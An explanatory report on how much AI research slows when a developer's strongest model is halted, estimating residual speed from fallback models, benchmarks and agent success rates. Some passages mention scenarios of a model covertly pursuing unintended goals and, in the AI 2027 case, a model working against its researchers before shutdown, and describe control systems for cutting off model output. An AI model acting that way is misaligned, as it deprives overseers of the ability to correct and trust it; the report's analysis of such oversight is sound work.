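# How much AI research slows when a developer's strongest model is halted but earlier and rival models remain usable

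## What a halt order stops and what it leaves running

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their large AI models to help build the next ones. A halt order is a binding instruction to stop using a model that a developer has already trained. A government or the developer's own management might issue one. If the order covers only the developer's strongest model, researchers can still use the developer's earlier models, the models its competitors sell, and the models that anyone can download. Researchers who lose the strongest model (the halted model) will turn to the best of what is left (the fallback model), and research will continue more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on what they were using the halted model for and how well the fallback model does the same work.

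### How developers use their own models

AI research is partly science and partly engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, lists the typical tasks of each. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. When the workshop met in July 2025, AI helped most with engineering, especially coding. One participant from a leading developer had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have written. Models also did a great deal of grading: they filtered training data and marked solutions to problems, which once needed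 human judgement.

Since then much of this work has passed to agents. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor and a computing cluster, to work through a task of many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who keep agents running throughout the day, often several at once. The agents write research code, monitor training runs and troubleshoot the company's own infrastructure. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results, and very little of what the agents produce is high-level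 planning. A halt therefore affects the building and running of experiments much more than the choice of what to study.

Researchers call this internal deployment or internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". That definition is too narrow for a halt order, because an order that covered only unreleased models would lapse once the model was released, even though staff would still be using it. A better definition is any use by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not outsiders also have the model.

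Developers often use their strongest model internally before anyone outside has it, partly because a model becomes useful to its makers before it is fit to sell. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. In July 2026 it was running experiments on a model named Astra, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* was still setting out the safeguards the model needed for release. Because spending on agents by OpenAI's staff jumped in late July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that they got the model then. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as other models that staff appear to have used before the public did.

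Developers may also hold a model back on purpose. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal and a fifth expected public release. A model kept internal could speed up only its owner's research. One participant added that others can distil a released model, which means training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it. This participant expected developers to keep the large model internal, distil it themselves and sell the result. Stix and colleagues think that some of the most advanced systems may stay internal for as long as they are in use.

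### The day after a halt

A hypothetical team of six at one of these developers is testing a change to how its models learn from feedback. On the evening of the order, each researcher has a few agents running on the strongest model. One is writing code for the next experiment, another is monitoring a small test model as it trains, and a third is sorting the previous day's results. Separate copies of the strongest model are grading the test model's answers.

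The agents stop almost at once. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models at work across the company's research and can cut off their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The test model's training run uses its own chips and is not covered by the order, so it may continue through the night with nothing monitoring it for crashes. If it depends on the halted model for grades, it stalls. The code, the datasets and the results that the agents produced before the order remain in the team's files.

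In the morning the team looks for a fallback model, and the obvious candidate is the halted model's predecessor. Customers are probably still paying for it, so copies are already loaded and the team's tools already connect to it. Switching may mean changing a setting. If the company has retired the predecessor, engineers must first load it from storage, which takes longer but needs no new training. The chips that ran the halted model are now idle, so they can run extra copies of the predecessor. The company may also have small models distilled from the halted one, and whether the team may use those depends on how the order defines the halted model.

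The team could start using a rival's paid online model the same afternoon if its managers are willing to send unreleased research code to a competitor. But it can buy only what the rival has released, and the rival may also be keeping its best model for internal use. If developers come to hold back their strongest models, as the interviewees expected, rivals' released models will become worse substitutes for the halted one over time.

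The remaining possibility is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download. The team runs it on the company's own machines, so no code leaves the company and no supplier can cut off access. But engineers have to set it up, and it may be further behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a rough estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

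The team is probably working with agents again within a day or two. Toner and colleagues observe that each new generation of models takes on tasks that previously needed a person. Losing one generation should therefore return roughly the latest batch of those tasks to people. The previous model can perhaps monitor a training run about as well as the halted one did, but a person would have to take over a long debugging job that only the halted model could finish. The team loses the halted model's advantage over its predecessor, which may be much smaller than the advantage of having AI help at all.

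OpenAI imposed a partial halt on 7 August 2026, when it confined Astra to research environments with higher security because preliminary evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that the other models already had about three times as many GPUs as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

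The 98% figure counts chips used for reinforcement learning, not the speed of research. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success, so the count mostly covers the models under experiment and not the agents that assist researchers. A chip that moves to a less promising experiment also still counts as busy. OpenAI had restricted Astra rather than banned it, and most Astra runs in the weeks before had tested new safety and security measures, so they are a poor baseline for ordinary research. The episode is good evidence that developers can move computing power to other work within days, but weak evidence about how much that work is worth.

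### Using, training and releasing

A halt order stops the use of a model that already exists. It is easily confused with stopping the training of a new model or the release of a finished one, because all three are called pauses. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced restrictions on release, training and use in connection with an essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks and adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before its researchers may use a new model for AI research. A standing rule that requires such a wait is a deployment lag. It restricts use, as a halt order does, but applies before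 researchers have come to rely on the model.

Of the three measures, only a stop on use takes away a model that researchers are already working with. A pause in release takes nothing from the developer's own staff. It mostly affects research at rival companies, which can lose a fallback because they cannot buy the unreleased model. A pause in training leaves every existing model in use, and researchers can go on collecting improvements for the next training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates from a simulation that Anthropic's pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, and expects the 14-day wait to matter more if it stays in force.

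Research, internal deployment and external deployment overlap in practice, although OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for each. Reinforcement learning, for example, consists largely of running the model on practice tasks, so a halt order needs to specify whether further training of a halted model counts as using it. It also needs to specify whether safety tests count. If the order leaves these questions open, the developer will decide them afterwards. Existing law has a similar weakness. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that an unclear line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" lets systems in daily operational use inside a company escape the rules.

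Amodei proposes that government should have the power to block internal training and internal deployment as well as commercial release. To use that power on a developer's strongest model, officials would also need to know which model that is and how the developer uses it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and submit quarterly summaries, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the law does not specify what information about internal deployments they must disclose.

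### Containing a model or slowing research

Some people may want a halt because they think a particular model is dangerous and want to contain it. Stix and colleagues worry, for example, about a developer that unknowingly hands its research to a system that covertly pursues goals nobody intended. For containment, every copy of the model must stop, but it matters little whether researchers have other models to use. If anything, a good fallback helps because it makes the order easier to obey. However, if the fault comes from data or training methods that the model shares with its predecessor, the predecessor may have a milder form of the same fault.

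Those who order a halt may instead want to slow AI research as a whole. Toner and colleagues describe the concern that if AI speeds up AI research, researchers, officials and the public will all have less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but still argues that developers need to slow down at this stage. How much a halt slows research depends almost entirely on which models remain usable. If every researcher switches to a model that is almost as good, research slows very little, even if all use of the halted model stops.

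OpenAI restricted Astra to contain it. The 85% figure doesn't show that the restriction failed, because the chips that moved to other models were no longer running the model that worried the company. If the aim had been to slow research, the same figure would look like failure, at least as far as chips are concerned. OpenAI says that computing power under new controls stays valuable and flexible, and that it will be put to other uses. Someone who wants a slowdown might therefore prefer a deployment lag, or a capability freeze, which bars AI research with any model above a stated level of capability. An order written to contain one model may also slow research somewhat, but nobody should assume so without an estimate.

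### Putting a number on what remains

Residual speed is the speed of research just after a halt divided by its speed just before. For example, suppose a commuter walks at 5 kilometres an hour and rides an electric bicycle at 20. If the manufacturer recalls the bicycle and the commuter switches to an older one that does 15, the residual speed is 15/20, or 75%.

Suppose research runs four times as fast with a developer's strongest model as it does without AI, and three times as fast with an older model. These numbers are the models' research speed multipliers. If the strongest model is halted and researchers switch to the older one, they work at 75% of their previous speed, which is the residual speed. The retained uplift is the share of the gain over research without AI that survives the halt, here (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or about 67%. It is lower than the residual speed because it leaves out the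 speed researchers would have without AI. If no other model were usable, the retained uplift would be zero, but research would continue at a residual speed of 25%.

The capability gap is how far the earlier model is behind the halted one, measured in benchmark points or months of progress. It does not translate directly into lost research time, because researchers also have to wait for experiment compute, the computing power they use to test ideas rather than to run agents. A team queuing for chips waits just as long with the weaker model as with the stronger one, though it will have to queue again if the weaker model wastes its turn on a badly written experiment.

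## How to calculate the research speed that remains

A first estimate of the slowdown needs only two numbers. Let m_h stand for the research speed multiplier of the halted model, and m_f for that of the best fallback model the order still allows. Residual speed is

r = m_f / m_h

and a halt of T days costs about T × (1 − r) days of progress, where a day means a day at the pace research had before the order.

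Suppose, for illustration, that m_h is 3 and m_f is 2.5. Then r is 0.83, so researchers lose about a sixth of their speed. In a 30-day halt, they do the work that would have taken 25 days with the halted model, a loss of five days. The retained uplift, (m_f − 1)/(m_h − 1), is 1.5/2, or 75%. If an order took away every AI model, m_f would fall to 1 and researchers would lose 20 of the 30 days.

Switching to the fallback model adds to the loss. If the team works without any AI for two days while engineers connect the fallback, it loses 1.3 days of progress in those two days and 4.7 in the other 28, for a total of six days instead of five. In a four-day halt, the switch would account for most of the loss.

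### What a multiplier counts

Published multipliers can measure different things. The multiplier in AI 2027, a near-future scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, covers only progress on algorithms and accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, compares research with AI to research without any AI made after 2024, so its baseline still includes older tools. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten people with outstanding forecasting records about a more than threefold increase in the overall rate of AI progress.

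Residual speed, r, does not depend on the baseline. If older tools already make researchers 1.2 times as fast as they would be with no AI, then multipliers of 3 and 2.5 over those tools become 3.6 and 3 over no AI, and r is still 0.83. Retained uplift, however, rises from 75% to 77%. If researchers overestimate both multipliers by the same proportion, that error also cancels out of r.

Whether a multiplier applies to algorithms or to all progress matters more. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and a halt order does not stop new chips from arriving. If the two halves add up, a multiplier of m on algorithms speeds up overall progress by (1 + m)/2. The illustrative multipliers of 3 and 2.5 then become 2 and 1.75, so overall progress continues at 88% of its earlier speed and the 30-day halt delays it by less than four days.

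### From a gap in months to a slowdown

Often nobody has estimated a multiplier for the fallback, but test results suggest that it is G months behind the halted model. If the multiplier has been doubling every d months, going back G months undoes G/d doublings, so

r = 2^(−G/d)

If the gap is three months (an assumed round number) and the doubling time is 12 months, r is 0.84 and a 30-day halt sets research back about five days. If the doubling time is three months, r is 0.5 and the halt sets research back 15 days. The same gap in months causes a longer delay as research accelerates.

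The doubling time in the formula must be that of the research speed multiplier. Skill at a particular task may double much faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI which speeds up coding about a hundredfold would speed up research only about fivefold. Someone who used the doubling time of coding speed instead would overestimate the slowdown.

The formula also goes wrong when multipliers are small. If m_h is 3, the gap is six months and the doubling time is three months, r is 0.25, which implies a fallback multiplier of 0.75. Researchers would be slower with the fallback than with no AI, so they would stop using it. Residual speed should therefore not go below 1/m_h, here 0.33. It may be safer to assume that the uplift, m − 1, is what doubles. A three-month gap with a three-month doubling time then takes the uplift from 2 to 1 and the multiplier from 3 to 2, so r is 0.67 instead of 0.5.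 With the same gap and doubling time but an m_h of 50, both methods give about 0.5.

Another method is to measure the gap between the models in capability instead of months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, treats research productivity as rising exponentially with capability. In its calibration, AI that surpasses top human experts in every field makes research ten times as fast as AI that automates coding does, given the same computing power. If the halted model were at the higher of those levels and the fallback were halfway between them, research would continue at 1/√10, or 32%, of its previous speed.

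### Experiment compute as a second input

A hundredfold speed-up in coding yields so little because researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland's fivefold figure comes mostly from the better use of the same chips that faster coding could allow. A developer could give most of its chips to the most urgent project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer runs on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more in each run (1.1 to 1.5). They lower the estimate slightly because copies of one model overlook the same things. The combined estimate is 5.8, which they reduce to 5 after considering what the breakdown leaves out.

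To include this bottleneck, treat research speed as the product of two inputs: experiment compute, C, and effective research labour, L, which is the combined work of people and their agents. Economists often use the formula

speed = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The halves in the formula give the two inputs equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. When σ is 0, the scarcer input alone sets the speed. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(C × L). Above 1, the inputs can replace each other fairly easily.

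Suppose a halt cuts effective labour from 10 to 5 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 1, speed falls from √10 to √5, a loss of 29%. If σ is 0.5, speed falls from 1.82 to 1.67, a loss of 8%, because a shortage of compute was already holding research back.

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of research speed when labour falls from 10 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2.58 | 41% |
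| Unlimited | 45% |

These losses depend on labour being plentiful before the halt. If labour instead falls from 1 to 0.5, with compute still at 1, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a loss of 33% and an elasticity of 1 gives 29%. A low elasticity reduces the loss from a halt only at a developer that has more research labour than its chips can support. That is probably more true of a developer with many thousands of agents than of one that uses AI mostly to help individual programmers.

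The equal weights are also a choice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of about 0.7, because wages make up around 70% of American spending on research and development. With an elasticity of 1, that weight raises the loss from 29% to 38%. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, partly for simplicity, though an appendix adds human labour. Taken literally, its main model implies that a halt would not slow progress on algorithms at all as long as the chips kept running.

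*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes an intermediate approach, calculating research speed as the model's research productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute. A fallback model that is 83% as productive therefore leaves research at 83% of its previous speed, whatever the developer's existing compute. Restoring the previous speed would require 44% more research compute.

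The multipliers in AI 2027 already include the wait for experiments, so correcting their ratio for this bottleneck would count it twice. The two-input formula is for estimates that start from labour, such as how many hours of work a model saves researchers.

### How easily labour replaces compute

The loss in the example ranges from nothing to 45%, depending on an elasticity that nobody knows. Whitfill and Wu made a first attempt to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the staffing, pay and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. The more extra compute per employee a company buys in response, the more easily it can presumably use compute in place of people.

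Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured compute as raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily. When they measured it as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its leading models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their model doesn't allow negative values, so they interpreted this result as meaning that compute and labour can barely replace each other.

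The answers differ because computing power got cheaper, but leading models grew so quickly that the price of one near-full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, wages made up a shrinking share of the companies' research spending. If the relevant price is that of computing power, the companies were buying more of it as it got cheaper and using it in place of people. If it is the price of a large experiment, they were spending more on something that had become expensive, presumably because they could not do without it.

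The data for raw compute are better. But if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of leading models should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely. Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong as a result. The raw-compute estimate is not very stable either. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, slightly below the level at which the inputs are easy substitutes.

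Both estimates also describe companies that had years to adjust, in a period when AI did little of the research. A halt takes effect overnight. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* lists several ways to get around a shortage of compute: drawing better conclusions from small experiments, making experiments more efficient, moving to methods that need less compute, and finding improvements that need no experiments. Most of these take time to set up, so labour and compute are probably harder to substitute for each other in the first weeks of a halt than over several years.

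Kokotajlo and Lifland offer a rough check that does not depend on company accounts. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median guess that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading developers, whose work needs more chips. Extending this reasoning, they estimate that making every researcher 30 times as fast, with no extra chips, would speed up research only about sevenfold. If the same proportional relationship holds for smaller changes, halving the speed of all research labour would slow research by about a third. That is close to the 29% in the example with an elasticity of 1, though a guess adjusted from six answers is weak evidence. For now it seems best to calculate the loss at elasticities of 0.5 and 1 and report the range.

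### When the fallback cannot finish the job

All these formulas treat the fallback as a slower version of the halted model. They fail when the halted model can finish a task unattended and the fallback cannot. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and any mistake stops it until a person intervenes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of such jobs alone, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 54%. The two models would look almost equal on a test of single steps, but the weaker one needs a person for more than twice as many jobs.

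Researchers' time may then become the bottleneck. OpenAI estimated a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, so researchers have to step in on the other 54%. If a fallback model finished only 30%, they would have to step in on 70%. If they had no spare time and each intervention took equally long, the company would complete tasks at 54/70, or 77%, of its earlier rate, even if the fallback wrote code just as fast.

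Running more copies of the fallback does not solve this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency gets more AI work out of the same chips, but only greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that people must do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly notes that when agents can help with only some parts of research, adding computing power to run them has diminishing returns unless human labour grows too. The simple ratio therefore understates the slowdown most for long jobs that run overnight or over a weekend, when nobody is there to restart them.

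A weaker model may also waste experiment compute. *TasteVal* (2026), a study that compares how well AI systems and human experts choose and design experiments, points out that better judgement in these tasks produces more progress per unit of experiment compute. Losing the halted model could therefore reduce both labour and effective compute. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, halving labour reduced research speed by 8%. If poorer choices also made the chips 20% less productive, the total reduction would be 24%. A developer short of chips therefore loses much more speed from poorer judgement than from reduced labour, although people can supply some of the missing judgement.

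### The halt in AI 2027

AI 2027 describes a halt of this kind and gives multipliers for research speed before it. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models called Agent-1 to Agent-4. In early 2026, Agent-1 multiplies the speed of the company's work on algorithms by 1.5, and a later version multiplies it by 2. The multiplier rises to 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027 and 4 with Agent-3 in March. It reaches 10 in June and 25 in August, then about 50 when Agent-4 arrives in September. Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. In one of the scenario's two endings, a committee of company and government officials votes to slow down, and the company eventually shuts down Agent-4 and restarts older models such as Agent-3.

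By then, AI 2027 puts Agent-4's multiplier at 70. It gives no figure for the restarted Agent-3, so the best available substitute is the August figure of 25. On that assumption, residual speed is 25/70, or 36%, and retained uplift is 35%. If Agent-3's multiplier were only 10, the June figure, residual speed would be 14%. The company soon trains a more transparent replacement, Safer-1, whose multiplier is 20. The table compares this halt with hypothetical halts at earlier points in the story.

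| Date in the scenario | Halted model | Fallback or replacement | Residual speed | Retained uplift | Cost of a 30-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 (3) | Agent-1 (2) | 67% | 50% | 10 days |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 (4) | Agent-2 (3) | 75% | 67% | 7.5 days |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 (50) | Agent-3 (25) | 50% | 49% | 15 days |
| After the shutdown | Agent-4 (70) | Agent-3 (25) | 36% | 35% | 19 days |
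| November 2027 | Agent-4 (70) | Safer-1 (20) | 29% | 28% | 21 days |

After losing almost two-thirds of its research speed, the company would still have a multiplier of 25, enough to make about two years' worth of ordinary progress on algorithms every month. The halt would not slow research to a pace that people can follow.

The scenario also shows how the same gap in months can slow research more at a later date. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, doubling in about a year. At that rate, a fallback model two months behind leaves 89% of the research speed. In August 2027, OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind and has a multiplier of 10, while OpenBrain's is 25. A fallback equal to the rival's models would leave 40% of the speed, which implies a doubling time of about a month and a half.

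The company did not stop all use of Agent-4 at once. According to a footnote, it used Agent-4 to help train the replacement, Safer-1, because people could hardly keep up unassisted. An order banning all use of Agent-4 from the start might therefore have delayed Safer-1 and lengthened the slowdown.

The figures are judgements, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecast relies substantially on intuition. For AI that matches the best human researchers but works faster and in many copies, one of their methods gives a multiplier of 26, with a 90% range from 8 to 139. Another gives 417, which they set aside as too high. The case is much more useful for practising the calculation than for predicting the effect of a real halt.

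The scenario also shows that the simple ratio is valid only for a limited time. By January 2028, a successor called Safer-2 roughly matches Agent-4 as it was in October. If the multiplier climbs steadily from 20 to 70 over about 60 days, the formula puts the total delay at about 26 days. But this assumes that the company would otherwise have stayed at 70, when Agent-4 would have gone on improving its successors. In the scenario's other ending, where the company keeps using Agent-4, by November 2027 it has a kind of AI researcher to which Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier of 250. Compared with that, Safer-1 leaves 8% of the speed, not 29%. The difference is probably small for a halt of a few weeks at today's pace, but over several generations of models the calculation needs a simulation that includes each model's effect on its successors.

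## How far the strongest model is ahead of the one before it

Developers rarely publish estimates of how much individual models speed up research. They and outside testers do publish benchmark scores, the lengths of tasks that models can finish, and estimates of how much AI overall has sped up research. If OpenAI's researchers had to go back from Astra to the model before it, these measures imply that they would keep between less than half and about nine-tenths of their research speed, depending on the measure used.

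### Points on a combined index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which allows comparisons between models from different periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year before. At the current rate, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

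*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. A week after the brief, Epoch reported that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The table shows how far these and earlier 2026 models were ahead of another model from the same developer.

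| Model | Earlier model | Gap in points | Gap in months, at 14 points a year | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | 11.5 | 10 | 5 |
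| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 4 | 2 |

If Anthropic's researchers lost Fable 5.2, they would go back to Opus 5.5, which the company released between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 169, until Fable 5.2 arrived, so Opus 5.5 cannot have scored above that if Epoch had rated it by then. Fable 5.2 is therefore at least five points, or about four months, ahead of Opus 5.5.

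The smaller gaps in the table are within the margin of error. Epoch's 90% interval for Opus 5, for example, runs from 158.9 to 164.7. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch's earlier analysis of whether progress had sped up and 153.1 in the September 2026 data. For the newest models, the table subtracts September scores from November ones, so those gaps could be off by about a point.

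The gap in months is less certain than the gap in points. Epoch fitted its trend to models released up to June 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored about six points above that trend, at the top of the range Epoch expected for a new leading model. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, the best score rose at about 27 points a year. At that pace, the eight points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra represent three and a half months of progress instead of seven. When a gap in months is converted into a residual speed, the multiplier's doubling time should come from the same period as the points-per-year figure.

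### How much longer the tasks get

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on software tasks that take an expert two hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

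Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the 50% horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the same doubling time applies within one developer's series of models, a model G months older has a horizon of

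27 × 2^(−G/3.6) hours

Going back two months, roughly the usual time between releases in the table, shortens the horizon from 27 hours to 18. Going back four months shortens it to 12 or 13 hours, and seven months to 7. A researcher who could give the halted model a job of more than three working days would have to limit its predecessor to jobs of a little over two days for the same chance of success.

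Even with a horizon a third shorter, the older model would finish many of the 27-hour tasks, though fewer than half, because the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer.

The horizon also covers only part of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement-based tasks that METR added. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A halt doesn't slow work that neither the halted model nor its predecessor can do, because people are already doing it.

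### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use agents, and this evidence is closer to real work than benchmarks are. For the first, from September 2026, OpenAI divided its agents' total running time by the hours its research staff worked. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

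Agent-workdays are a poor measure of a halt's effect because a slower model takes longer to do the same work. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer. In simulations, Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks at about 40 minutes each, and Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A team that went back to Sol would log nearly twice as many agent-hours on the same tasks and finish fewer of them. Per hour of running time, Sol completes 48% as many tasks as Astra. Developers can make up much of that difference by running more copies at once, so the main effect is that they need more chips, unless a researcher is waiting for the answer.

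How often agents succeed at what researchers ask of them is a more useful measure. For the September report, OpenAI had an agent read past sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent in that session had succeeded. It left out sessions with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. In the second report, from November, OpenAI estimated that agents had finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in March and 46% in October.

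The odds of success (successes divided by failures) nearly tripled in those seven months. If they rose steadily, agents from two months before October would have finished about 39% of the tasks, and researchers would have to step in on 61% of tasks instead of 54%. If researchers' time again limits output, the company would complete tasks at 54/61, or 89%, of its previous rate. With agents as unreliable as those of March, the rate would fall to 70%.

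The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If the odds of success improved equally fast for both, going back to agents two months older would leave people with 26% of the training-run checks instead of 21%, an increase of a quarter. They would have to step in on 80% of the inference tasks instead of 75%, an increase of only 7%. Researchers would therefore probably notice a halt most in the work they had largely handed over to agents.

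Factors other than the model also affected these figures. OpenAI's tools improved between March and October and its staff became better at using agents, and both gains would remain after a halt. But researchers also gave the agents more complex work as the models improved, which would hide some of the difference between an old model and a new one.

Reliance on agents is also growing fast. OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices customers pay. The same gap between two models would have affected much more of the company's work in October than in August.

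### What developers estimate for each model

Anthropic publishes estimates of research speedup in its risk reports and in its system cards, which describe the tests of a new model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimate as at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later system card for a Haiku model. Both numbers describe how much faster Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising than they used to, judged over many months. Haiku is also Anthropic's line of small models, and nobody suggests that it replaced Opus in research. The ratio of the two numbers therefore doesn't show that going back to Opus 5.5 would leave 88% of the speed. The estimate rose again, to 1.9, when METR added more of Anthropic's internal models to the data.

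That last figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

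The 1.9 figure is for Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight to give the unpublished part. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

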